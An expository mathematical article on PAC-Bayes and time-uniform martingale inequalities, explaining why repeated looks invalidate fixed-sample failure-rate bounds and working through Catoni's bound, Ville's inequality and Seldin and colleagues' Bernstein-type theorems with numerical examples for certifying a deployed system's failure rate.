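# PAC-Bayes inequalities for martingales and for data that arrive one observation at a time

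## Why repeated looks invalidate an ordinary failure-rate bound

PAC-Bayes inequalities are theorems of statistical learning theory that bound the true error rate of a predictor chosen using data. Before the data arrive, the analyst fixes a probability distribution, called the prior, over all the predictors she might use. Afterwards she may choose any other distribution, called the posterior, but the bound widens as the posterior moves further from the prior. These two distributions account for the "Bayes" in the name, though the guarantee does not depend on Bayes's rule. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of learning. The theory began in the late 1990s with the work of John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester. As Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) recount in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*,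 it has since produced non-trivial guarantees for support vector machines and neural networks, among others.

Most of these theorems assume a sample size fixed in advance, and many also assume independent observations. A system in daily use meets neither condition, because people check the running total whenever they like and today's observation may depend on what the system did yesterday. PAC-Bayes inequalities for martingales allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, and time-uniform inequalities hold at every sample size at once. Together they could provide a certificate (an upper bound on a failure rate, with its error probability and its assumptions) that an operator can update throughout deployment without a separate correction for each look.

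### The operator who looks every evening

Suppose an operator checks a sample of her system's outputs every day. Each evening she computes a 95% upper bound on the failure rate from all the checks so far. If the bound is below her 2% target, she stops checking and deploys the system widely. If the bound looks too high, she retrains.

Suppose the true failure rate is 2.1%. On any single evening chosen in advance, the bound has about a 5% chance of falling below that rate. But she acts on the first evening when the bound is low enough, and on such evenings the sample's failure rate tends, by chance, to be lower than the system's. To be safe under any stopping rule, she needs a limit on the probability that at least one of her bounds over the whole period falls below the true rate, which the ordinary derivation does not provide.

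Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials. Peter Armitage came to it from wartime munitions work, where inspectors sampled fuses to decide whether to pass a batch and could stop early when the answer was clear. In an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) explained that the usual error formulas apply to a single analysis, and that repeated testing raises the chance of finding a difference that is not there. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) had calculated this increase for binomial, normal and exponential observations in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*.

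Their figures are for significance tests, but they also apply to confidence intervals. A 5% test rejects the true value exactly when the matching 95% interval misses it, so the chance of at least one false positive is also the chance of at least one miss. The table gives that chance for two-sided tests. The first column of results is from a 1978 article, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The second is from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003), which reproduces the 1969 values for paired comparisons with a binary outcome, tested after every pair.

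| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Normal data | Binary data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | |
| 5 | 0.14 | |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.227 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | |
| Unlimited | 1 | |

Later simulations agree well with the normal column. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated survival times instead of normal data and got a false-positive rate of about 0.14 for five looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 20,000 trials with 100 looks each and found a false positive in 37.6% of them.

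Failures are binary, so the lower column applies here. Part of the gap comes from small samples. With five pairs, even a unanimous result has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so the first five looks cannot produce a false positive. After a hundred looks, the error rate is still more than four times the nominal rate.

The table covers two-sided intervals, but the operator's bound is one-sided. With normal data, misses above and below are equally likely, so the chance that the interval's upper end is too low at least once in twenty looks is at least half of the table's 0.25. A one-sided 95% upper bound is closer to the estimate than that upper end, so it misses at least as often. Over twenty evenings, she therefore has at least a 12% chance of publishing a bound that is too low, although she believed the chance was 5%.

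If she knew how many looks she would take, she could correct for this by making each one stricter. McPherson published a method for clinicians in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, report that for ten looks he set the threshold at 1.07% per look, which brings the total chance of error back to 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give a stricter threshold of 0.5%, because it ignores that successive looks share most of their data and so tend to go wrong together. Both corrections require a last look, but a deployed system is monitored with no set end.

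### What happens with unlimited looks

The entry of 1 in the bottom row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Let $S_n$ be the sum of $n$ independent observations, each measured from its true mean, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one observation. With probability one,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{S_n}{\sigma\sqrt{2n\log\log n}} = 1, \qquad \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{S_n}{\sigma\sqrt{2n\log\log n}} = -1 .$$

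A fixed-time bound allows for a deviation of $c\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is a constant such as 1.645. The factor $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ in the law of the iterated logarithm eventually exceeds any constant, so the sum's deviation exceeds this allowance infinitely often in both directions. An operator who keeps looking forever will therefore, with probability 1, see a bound below the true failure rate.

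The eventual failure can take a very long time to occur. The factor $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ passes 1.645 at around 50 observations but reaches 3 only at about $10^{39}$. In practice, the error rates that matter are those in the finite rows of the table. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online A/B tests, simulated the same kind of monitoring and found error rates above twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations, an ordinary size for a web experiment, even under a policy that used a post-hoc power calculation to decide when to stop.

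With a sufficiently loose bound, the problem does not show up in practice. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, so its 95% upper bound has an allowance of $1.22\sqrt{n}$ on the total loss, whatever the variance. For a system that fails 2% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.14 and the allowance is nearly nine standard deviations of the total, so daily looks will not find the bound violated. But after 10,000 checks the margin is still 1.2 percentage points, more than half the failure rate itself, and the theorem covers only one look. An operator has good reason to tighten the bound by using the low variance, but doing so brings the repeated-looks problem back in full.

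### Catoni's bound and what it holds fixed

So far we have considered a single system that nobody tuned on the data. PAC-Bayes bounds remove that restriction, and stating them requires some notation.

A predictor $\theta$ is one fully specified version of the system. Its loss on an observation $Z$ is $f(Z,\theta)$, a number in $[0,1]$. The expected loss is $R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[f(Z,\theta)]$, which is the failure rate when the loss is always 0 or 1. The empirical risk $\hat R_n(\theta)$ is the average loss on $n$ observations. The analyst fixes the prior $\nu$, a distribution over predictors, before seeing any data. Afterwards, she can choose any distribution over predictors as the posterior $\rho$. To use $\rho$, the system draws a predictor from it at random, so its failure rate is the average $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)$.

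The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\rho$ has moved from $\nu$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{d\rho}{d\nu}(\theta)\right].$$

The divergence of $\rho$ from $\nu$ is zero when the two coincide and infinite when $\rho$ gives weight to predictors to which $\nu$ gives none. If $\nu$ spreads its weight evenly over $K$ predictors and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\log K$, or 0.69 for two predictors and 13.8 for a million. Even a search over a very large number of predictors can therefore add little to the bound.

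Olivier Catoni's bound of 2003, in the form that Chugg and colleagues give, runs as follows for independent observations. Fix $\nu$, $\delta$, $n$ and a number $\lambda>0$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_n(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

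The first term on the right is the failure rate the operator observed. The second accounts for the randomness of $n$ bounded losses. The third accounts for the search and the confidence level, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the second and third terms.

With $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$, $\lambda=800$ and an observed failure rate of 1%, the second term is 0.01. If the posterior has a KL term of 5, the third term is also 0.01, and the certificate is 3%. A posterior equal to the prior would get 2.4%, and one with a KL term of 20 would get 4.9%. The best value of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))}$, which is close to 800 for a KL term of 5. But this formula can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because the KL term depends on the data and $\lambda$ must not.

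In the statement, "for all $\rho$" comes after "with probability at least $1-\delta$", so the bound still holds if the analyst chooses the posterior $\rho$ after seeing the data. But "fix $n$" comes before the probability statement, so the guarantee doesn't cover a stopping day chosen from the data. If she recomputes the bound every evening with that evening's $n$, she relies on a separate guarantee each time, each with its own 5% chance of failing.

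### How one inequality covers every posterior

It is not obvious how a single 5% can pay for infinitely many posteriors. The usual device for several claims at once is a union bound, which adds up their error probabilities, and it breaks down when the claims are uncountably many. PAC-Bayes proofs use a change-of-measure formula instead, due to Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function $h$ of the predictor for which the left side is finite,

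$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\,e^{h(\theta)}=\sup_{\rho}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}h(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)\right\}.$$

Two predictors, $a$ and $b$, illustrate this. Let the prior give each of them weight one half, and let $h(a)=2$ and $h(b)=0$. The left side is $\log\left(\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12\right)=1.43$. A posterior with equal weights has an average of 1 and a divergence of 0, so the right side is 1. Putting all the weight on $a$ gives $2-0.69=1.31$, and putting it all on $b$ gives $-0.69$. The best posterior puts 88% on $a$ and makes the two sides equal. No posterior makes the right side larger than the left, so an upper bound on the left side also bounds the right side for every posterior.

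To get Catoni's bound, take $h(\theta)=\lambda\left(R(\theta)-\hat R_n(\theta)\right)-\lambda^2/(8n)$. This is large when the sample flatters predictor $\theta$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard estimate for bounded variables, gives $\mathbb{E}\,e^{h(\theta)}\le 1$ for each predictor separately, so the prior-weighted average $M=\tfrac12e^{h(a)}+\tfrac12e^{h(b)}$ also has expected value at most 1. Markov's inequality (a nonnegative variable with mean at most 1 reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$) then gives $M<1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever that happens, the change-of-measure formula yields

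$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}h(\theta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)$$

for every $\rho$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and rearranging gives the bound.

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, stress that the formula is a deterministic relation. Randomness enters only through $M$, so one use of Markov's inequality is enough.

The argument also shows why the prior must not depend on the data. Suppose the analyst looks at the data and then puts all the prior weight on whichever of $a$ and $b$ has the larger $h$. Then $M$ becomes the larger of $e^{h(a)}$ and $e^{h(b)}$. Its mean may exceed 1, and the argument bounds it only by 2, or by a million if there are a million predictors.

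### Fair games

The argument above does not cover checking the failure rate every evening. To cover repeated checks, the proof needs a quantity that can be bounded at all times at once, and the theory of gambling supplies one, the nonnegative martingale.

A filtration is the growing record of what has happened: $\mathcal F_t$ holds all the information available after $t$ observations. A quantity for round $t$ is predictable if $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ already determines it. A martingale is a process $S_t$, known at time $t$, whose expected next value given the record is its present value:

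$$\mathbb{E}[S_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=S_t .$$

If the left side is at most $S_t$, the process is a supermartingale.

Suppose a gambler bets on tosses of a fair coin, winning or losing her stake each time. She chooses each stake using only the results of earlier tosses, so the stakes are predictable. Her gain on each toss has expected value zero given the past, which makes the gains a martingale difference sequence and her running total a martingale. The gains need not be independent. If she doubles her stake after every loss, the size of her next gain or loss depends on the last result, but the game is still fair. If the house takes a small fee on each toss, her total becomes a supermartingale. If she also starts with £1 and cannot borrow, her wealth never falls below zero, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale.

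Failure counts fit this picture with little effort. Write $\mu_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[f(Z_i,\theta)\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]$ for the conditional risk, the expected loss of predictor $\theta$ in round $i$ given everything before it. The differences $\mu_i(\theta)-f(Z_i,\theta)$ form a martingale difference sequence, however the observations depend on one another. Their sum can go negative, so it needs a transformation, and the exponential one works:

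$$N_t(\theta)=\exp\left\{\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mu_i(\theta)-f(Z_i,\theta)\right)-\frac{\lambda^2t}{8}\right\},\qquad N_0(\theta)=1 .$$

The $\lambda$ here is per observation and corresponds to $\lambda/n$ in Catoni's bound. By Hoeffding's lemma, the expected value of $e^{\lambda(\mu_t-f_t)}$ given the past is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, and the subtracted term cancels this factor. So $N_t(\theta)$ is a nonnegative supermartingale. It behaves like the wealth of someone who bets in each round that the system will fail less often than its true risk implies, and it grows large only if the system keeps failing less often than that.

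### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler is unlikely ever to get rich. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, point out that the result often carries the name of Joseph Doob, who himself acknowledged Ville's priority at length. For a nonnegative supermartingale with $N_0=1$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

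$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } N_t\ge 1/\delta\right)\le\delta .$$

To prove the bound, let $\tau$ be the first time at which $N_t\ge1/\delta$, with $\tau=\infty$ if that never happens. Consider the process stopped at $\tau$, whose value at time $T$ is $N_{\min(T,\tau)}$. It is still a supermartingale, because it equals the original process up to $\tau$ and is constant afterward. Hence $\mathbb{E}[N_{\min(T,\tau)}]\le1$ for every $T$. If $\tau\le T$, the stopped value is at least $1/\delta$, so Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}(\tau\le T)\le\delta$. Since $\delta$ does not depend on $T$, letting $T\to\infty$ gives $\mathbb{P}(\tau<\infty)\le\delta$.

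Markov's inequality, applied directly to $N_T$, gives the same $\delta$ for one time $T$ chosen in advance, whereas Ville's inequality gives it for all times together. Ville's bound cannot be improved in general. For example, a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all her money on each toss of a fair coin reaches £16 with probability exactly 1/16, which equals the bound.

Howard and colleagues compare two classical results that differ in just this respect. Suppose a gambler bets at most £1 a toss in a fair game. By Hoeffding's inequality, her chance of being £245 or more ahead after exactly 10,000 tosses is at most 5%. By an inequality that David Blackwell published in 1997, her chance of *ever* being ahead by more than $122.5+0.01225\,t$ pounds, at any toss $t$, is also at most 5%. This line equals £245 at toss 10,000, so Blackwell's event contains Hoeffding's and has the same guarantee.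 At other tosses the line is looser than Hoeffding's inequality applied to that toss alone. For example, it is 25% higher at both 2,500 and 40,000 tosses. The section "What validity at all sample sizes costs" discusses how small this excess can be made across all times.

A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* uses the same tool for testing. The naive rule produced 37.6% false positives. The simulation also tested a rule that tracks a process that starts at 1 and is a martingale when the treatment has no effect, and rejects only when the process reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, this rule's false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%, however many looks there are. According to the review, the rule is cautious in practice, because the simulated analyst looks only after every tenth pair of pupils and can miss a crossing between looks, and because the process uses part of its error allowance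 on effect sizes far from any that occur.

### Over posteriors, over time

A bound can therefore be uniform in two ways. Uniformity over posteriors comes from the change-of-measure formula and lets the analyst use the data to choose the predictor. Uniformity over time comes from Ville's inequality and lets her use the data to choose when to report. Catoni's bound is uniform only over posteriors. Ville's inequality applied to $N_t(\theta)$ is uniform only over time, so its guarantee holds for an operator who watches one system forever, but not for one who watches fifty versions and then reports on the best.

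A fixed-time PAC-Bayes bound has the form "for each $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$", while a time-uniform bound has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ and all $\rho$". The operator who retrains and re-certifies needs the second form, because both her system and the day she stops depend on what she has seen. Chugg and colleagues obtain it by averaging the processes $N_t(\theta)$ over the prior and then applying Ville's inequality. "The supermartingale recipe for bounds that hold at every sample size" gives the general version of this step.

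Dependence between observations is a separate problem from repeated looks. The inequalities that Seldin and colleagues proved for martingales allow every observation to depend on the whole past, but each holds at only one sample size.

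## The PAC-Bayes-Bernstein inequality for martingales

Catoni's bound uses Hoeffding's lemma, so it does not account for the variance of the losses. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance, which is small when failures are rare. Seldin and colleagues combined a martingale form of Bernstein's inequality with the change-of-measure formula. For a system that fails 1% of the time, their inequality is about four times tighter than a bound based on the range of the losses alone.

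### One martingale for each predictor

Suppose the operator's system releases an output when a quality score passes a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Each threshold is a predictor. Once she has checked an output by hand, she can work out whether each threshold would have handled it wrongly, so one log of checks gives a loss for every threshold at once. For each $\theta$, define

$$D_i(\theta)=\mu_i(\theta)-f(Z_i,\theta),\qquad M_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta),\qquad V_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\left[D_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\right].$$

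$M_n(\theta)$ is the martingale in the exponent of the earlier process $N_t(\theta)$. $V_n(\theta)$ is the martingale's predictable variance, called predictable because the record before round $i$ determines the $i$-th term. For a posterior $\rho$, $M_n(\rho)$ and $V_n(\rho)$ are the averages of $M_n(\theta)$ and $V_n(\theta)$ over $\theta\sim\rho$.

The martingales evolve together and depend on one another. For example, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 fail on mostly the same outputs, and the operator may use today's results for all thresholds to choose which outputs to check tomorrow. The inequality allows this dependence because it requires only that each $D_i(\theta)$ has mean zero given the record, which includes the past losses of every predictor.

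A union bound cannot cover a continuum of thresholds. Uncountably many positive numbers have an infinite sum, so any division of $\delta$ gives all but countably many thresholds a share of zero, and no bound holds for those thresholds.

The KL term avoids this by penalizing the choice of a region of thresholds instead of a single one. With a uniform prior on $[0,1]$, a posterior spread evenly over an interval of width 0.001 has a KL term of $\log 1000$, or 6.9. A KL term of 10 corresponds to an interval about 1/22,000 wide. A posterior on a single threshold has an infinite KL term, so the bound is useless for it.

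### The inequality for a fixed λ

The proof begins with one predictor and an elementary fact: $e^x\le 1+x+(e-2)x^2$ whenever $x\le1$. Losses lie in $[0,1]$, so $D_i(\theta)\le1$, and for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 we can put $x=\lambda D_i(\theta)$. Now take the expected value given the past. The linear term vanishes because $D_i(\theta)$ has mean zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda D_i(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\right]\le1+(e-2)\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\right]\le\exp\left\{(e-2)\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\right]\right\}.$$

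The second step uses $1+y\le e^y$. The right side is known before round $i$, so dividing by it gives a factor whose conditional mean is at most 1. Multiplying these factors together and removing them one at a time, starting from the last round, gives Bernstein's exponential inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\left\{\lambda M_n(\theta)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_n(\theta)\right\}\le1 .$$

The rest follows the proof of Catoni's bound, with $h(\theta)=\lambda M_n(\theta)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_n(\theta)$. The average of $e^{h(\theta)}$ over the prior again has mean at most 1. The predictors need not be independent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are dependent. Markov's inequality and the change-of-measure formula then bound $M_n(\rho)$ for every $\rho$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Repeating the argument for $-M_n$ uses the other $\delta/2$.

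The result is Theorem 7 of the paper. Fix $\nu$, $\delta$, $n$ and $\lambda\in(0,1]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$ at once,

$$|M_n(\rho)|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(2/\delta)}{\lambda}+(e-2)\lambda V_n(\rho).$$

If the differences can be as large as $B$ instead of 1, the condition on $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda\le1/B$. Dividing by $n$ turns the left side into the gap between the observed failure rate and the average conditional risk over the $n$ rounds. When the conditional risk changes from round to round, the certificate covers its average over the logged rounds, not the risk in the next round.

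Seldin and colleagues give no numerical example, but their formulas are easy to evaluate. Take $n=10{,}000$ checks, a failure rate of 1% in every round, a KL term of 10 and $\delta=0.05$. The variance of one loss is $0.01\times0.99$, so $V_n(\rho)=99$ if every predictor in the posterior fails at this rate. The numerator of the first term is $10+\log40=13.7$. The best $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(2/\delta)}{(e-2)V_n(\rho)}}=0.44,$$

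and the deviation is 62.4 failures, or 0.0062 as a rate. A posterior equal to the prior would have a deviation of 0.0032, so the search accounts for about half of the total.

### Why no single λ is enough

As with Catoni's bound, the operator can't know the best $\lambda$ in advance, because it depends on the posterior, here through the variance as well as the KL term. If she uses a $\lambda$ that is $r$ times the best one, the bound is multiplied by $(r+1/r)/2$. An error of a factor of 2 makes the bound 25% larger, and an error of a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large.

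Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, write out the bound obtained by substituting the formula for $\lambda^*$ after seeing the data, and label it invalid. Markov's inequality applies to one random variable, and each $\lambda$ defines a different one. Choosing the most favourable $\lambda$ after seeing the data is the same mistake as choosing the most favourable time to stop.

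An earlier version of the work, *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2011), has the analyst guess a variance $\bar V$ before seeing the data and set $\lambda=\sqrt{L/((e-2)\bar V)}$, where $L$ contains the confidence level but not the KL term. At a single sample size $L$ is $\log(2/\delta)$, and in the example a correct guess of 99 gives a deviation of 0.0076. To be safe, the analyst could guess 2,500, the largest variance that 10,000 losses in $[0,1]$ can have. The deviation is then 0.031, and most of the benefit of the small variance is lost.

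Another option is to choose $\lambda$ on the first half of the data and compute the bound on the second. Flynn and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the deviation by about $\sqrt2$, because the bound uses only half the observations. In the example, the deviation would be about 0.0088.

### A geometric grid of λ values

Theorem 8 uses all the data. It takes a union bound over a finite list of $\lambda$ values, so the inequality holds simultaneously for every value on the list, and the operator may choose one after seeing the data.

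The list has to cover every $\lambda$ that could turn out to be best. The KL term is at least 0 and the variance at most $n$, so $\lambda^*$ cannot fall below $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/((e-2)n)}$, which is 0.023 in the example. The proof already requires $\lambda\le1$. Between these limits, the grid is a geometric sequence: each value is $c$ times the one before, for some $c>1$ fixed in advance, and the value 1 completes the list. Equal ratios are the natural spacing because the loss from a wrong $\lambda$ depends only on its ratio to the best one. The number of values is

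$$m=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\log c}\log\sqrt{\frac{(e-2)n}{\log(2/\delta)}}\right\rceil+1 .$$

Each value gets an error probability of $\delta/m$, which replaces $\log(2/\delta)$ by $\log(2m/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ whose best $\lambda$ (now computed with $\log(2m/\delta)$) is at most 1 then satisfies

$$|M_n(\rho)|\le(1+c)\sqrt{(e-2)V_n(\rho)\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)} .$$

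In the example with $c=1.1$, the grid has 41 values, which add $\log41=3.7$ to the 13.7. The formula then gives a deviation of 0.0074, about 18% larger than the 0.0062 obtained when an oracle chooses the best $\lambda$. A hundred times as much data would need only 65 values, because $m$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, and $m$ enters the bound through its own logarithm.

Part of this increase in the bound comes from the formula, not the grid. In the proof, the chosen $\lambda$ lies between $\lambda^*$ and $c\lambda^*$, and the factor $1+c$ is a convenient upper bound for $c+1/c$. Instead of using the formula, the operator can evaluate the fixed-$\lambda$ bound, with $\log(2m/\delta)$ in place of $\log(2/\delta)$, at every value in the grid and report the smallest result.

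| Ratio $c$ | Values in the grid | Deviation by the formula | Deviation at the best value in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 382 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 1.1 | 41 | 0.0074 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0100 | 0.0069 |

With direct evaluation, a grid of seven values of $\lambda$ gives a slightly tighter bound than a grid of 41. The coarser grid has a smaller union-bound penalty, and one of its values is within about 23% of the best $\lambda$, which loosens the bound by only 3%.

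When the best $\lambda$ would exceed 1, the theorem uses $\lambda=1$ and the bound becomes $2\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(2m/\delta)\right)$. This happens when failures are very rare or the posterior is far from the prior. At a failure rate of 0.1%, for instance, the variance is only 10, and the deviation is 0.0035, more than three times the failure rate. Lowering the variance further does not tighten the certificate here, because the KL term determines its size.

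### Using ranges instead of variances

Seldin and colleagues also prove a version for operators who know only the range of the losses. Flynn and colleagues show why the proof hardly changes. They derive the bounds in their survey from a single theorem, whose only condition is that $\exp\{\lambda A-\lambda^2B^2/2\}$ has mean at most 1 for each predictor, where $A$ is the deviation and $B^2$ some measure of its spread. For Bernstein's inequality, $B^2$ is $2(e-2)V_n(\theta)$. The Hoeffding-Azuma inequality supplies a spread that depends only on the range: if $D_i(\theta)$ always lies in an interval $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$, then $B^2=\tfrac14\sum_i(\beta_i-\alpha_i)^2$. This gives Theorem 5:

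$$|M_n(\rho)|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(2/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{i=1}^n(\beta_i-\alpha_i)^2 .$$

$\lambda$ has no upper limit, and every quantity on the right side is known. For losses in $[0,1]$ each interval has length 1, so the sum is $n$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.105 and the deviation is 0.026. The operator would have to certify 3.6%, compared with 1.6% under the Bernstein bound at its best $\lambda$.

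The difference comes from the coefficient of $\lambda$, which is $n/8=1{,}250$ in the Hoeffding-Azuma bound and $(e-2)V_n(\rho)=71$ in the Bernstein bound. The deviation at the best $\lambda$ grows with the square root of this coefficient, which accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}250/71}\approx 4.2$. For failure rates between about 22% and 78%, the variance is so large that the Hoeffding-Azuma bound is tighter.

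Here too the best $\lambda$ depends on the posterior, so Theorem 6 uses another grid. Since $\lambda$ has no upper limit, the grid is infinite and can't give every value the same error probability. The $i$-th value, counting from 0, gets $\delta\,2^{-(i+1)}$, and these shares sum to $\delta$. A posterior further from the prior needs a larger $\lambda$, which has a smaller share and so adds a larger logarithmic term to the bound. With $c=1.1$, the proof's rule selects $i=6$ in the example, which adds a term of $7\log2=4.9$, and the deviation rises from 0.026 to 0.031. The formula printed in the theorem takes the logarithm of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)/\log(2/\delta)$, which is undefined when the posterior equals the prior. The rule in the proof avoids this by adding 1 inside the logarithm.

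### A version for a constant failure rate

Theorem 4 needs neither a variance nor a $\lambda$, but it assumes that each predictor has the same conditional risk in every round: $\mu_i(\theta)=b(\theta)$ for all $i$. It measures the gap between two rates $p$ and $q$ by the binary KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the theorem, with $b(\rho)$ for the average of $b(\theta)$ over the posterior, is

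$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_n(\theta)\,\middle\|\,b(\rho)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n} .$$

The proof takes $h(\theta)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_n(\theta)\|b(\theta))$ and needs a bound on the mean of $e^{h(\theta)}$. Seldin and colleagues first prove a comparison lemma: for any convex function of losses in $[0,1]$, replacing each loss by an independent coin toss with the same conditional mean can only raise the expected value. It is then enough to study $n$ independent tosses of a coin with bias $b$. The probability of $k$ heads times $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|b)}$ equals

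$$\binom nk\left(\frac kn\right)^k\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{n-k},$$

because every factor of $b$ cancels. This is the probability that a coin of bias $k/n$ gives $k$ heads, so it is at most 1. Adding up the $n+1$ possible values of $k$ gives the $n+1$ in the theorem.

If the operator counts 100 failures in the example's 10,000 checks, the right side is 0.00222, and the largest $b$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.01\|b)\le0.00222$ is 1.81%. A sharper estimate, valid from $n=8$, replaces $n+1$ by $2\sqrt n$ and lowers this to 1.73%. A common shortcut, Pinsker's inequality, bounds $|p-q|$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)/2}$. Solving for $b$ numerically is better, because the shortcut loses the advantage of a low failure rate and would give 4.3%. In experiments by Flynn and colleagues on learning from logged decisions, numerical inversion of this bound gave the tightest guarantees of all the bounds they compared.

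The assumption of a constant conditional risk is especially restrictive for binary losses. If a predictor's loss is always 0 or 1, and its probability of being 1 is $b$ whatever happened before, then its losses are independent. For a single system with binary failures, Theorem 4 therefore allows no dependence over time. The theorem's extra generality helps with graded losses, whose spread may depend on the past while their mean stays fixed. If the operator retrains the system or its users change, the assumption will usually fail, and she will need the Bernstein or the Hoeffding-Azuma version.

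### Replacing the variance with something observable

The operator can't yet certify the Bernstein figure of 0.0074, because it uses the true variance, $V_n(\rho)=99$, which she can't observe. The variance depends on the conditional risks she wants to bound. Using the worst case of 1/4 per round would be safe, but even at the best $\lambda$ the deviation would be 0.031, which is worse than Hoeffding-Azuma.

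For losses in $[0,1]$, a simple remedy is available, since the conditional variance of a loss is never more than its conditional mean. Hence $V_n(\rho)\le nR$, where $R$ is the average conditional risk under $\rho$. Putting this into the fixed-$\lambda$ bound gives an inequality with $R$ on both sides, and solving it yields

$$R\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_n(\theta)+\dfrac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n}}{1-(e-2)\lambda}$$

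for every $\lambda$ in the grid. With 100 observed failures, the same KL term and the grid of 41 values, the certificate is 2.0%. Every quantity in it is observable, and the conditional risks may vary from round to round.

A tighter remedy replaces the expected squares in $V_n$ by observed ones. It rests on a different elementary inequality: for $x\le1$ and $0<\lambda<1$,

$$e^{-\lambda x-a(\lambda)x^2}\le1-\lambda x,\qquad a(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda .$$

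Let $m_i(\theta)$ be any predictable guess, between 0 and 1, at the loss in round $i$, and put $x=f(Z_i,\theta)-m_i(\theta)$. Taking the expected value given the past and using $1-y\le e^{-y}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left\{\lambda D_i(\theta)-a(\lambda)\left(f(Z_i,\theta)-m_i(\theta)\right)^2\right\}\,\middle|\,\mathcal F_{i-1}\right]\le1 .$$

The rest of the proof is the same as before, except that $a(\lambda)$ times the observed sum of squares replaces $(e-2)\lambda^2V_n(\theta)$. The guess $m_i=0$ gives the "unexpected" Bernstein inequality, so called because the squared loss appears without an expectation. Setting $m_i$ to the average of the earlier losses gives an empirical Bernstein inequality, in which the sum of squares is close to $n$ times the sample variance.

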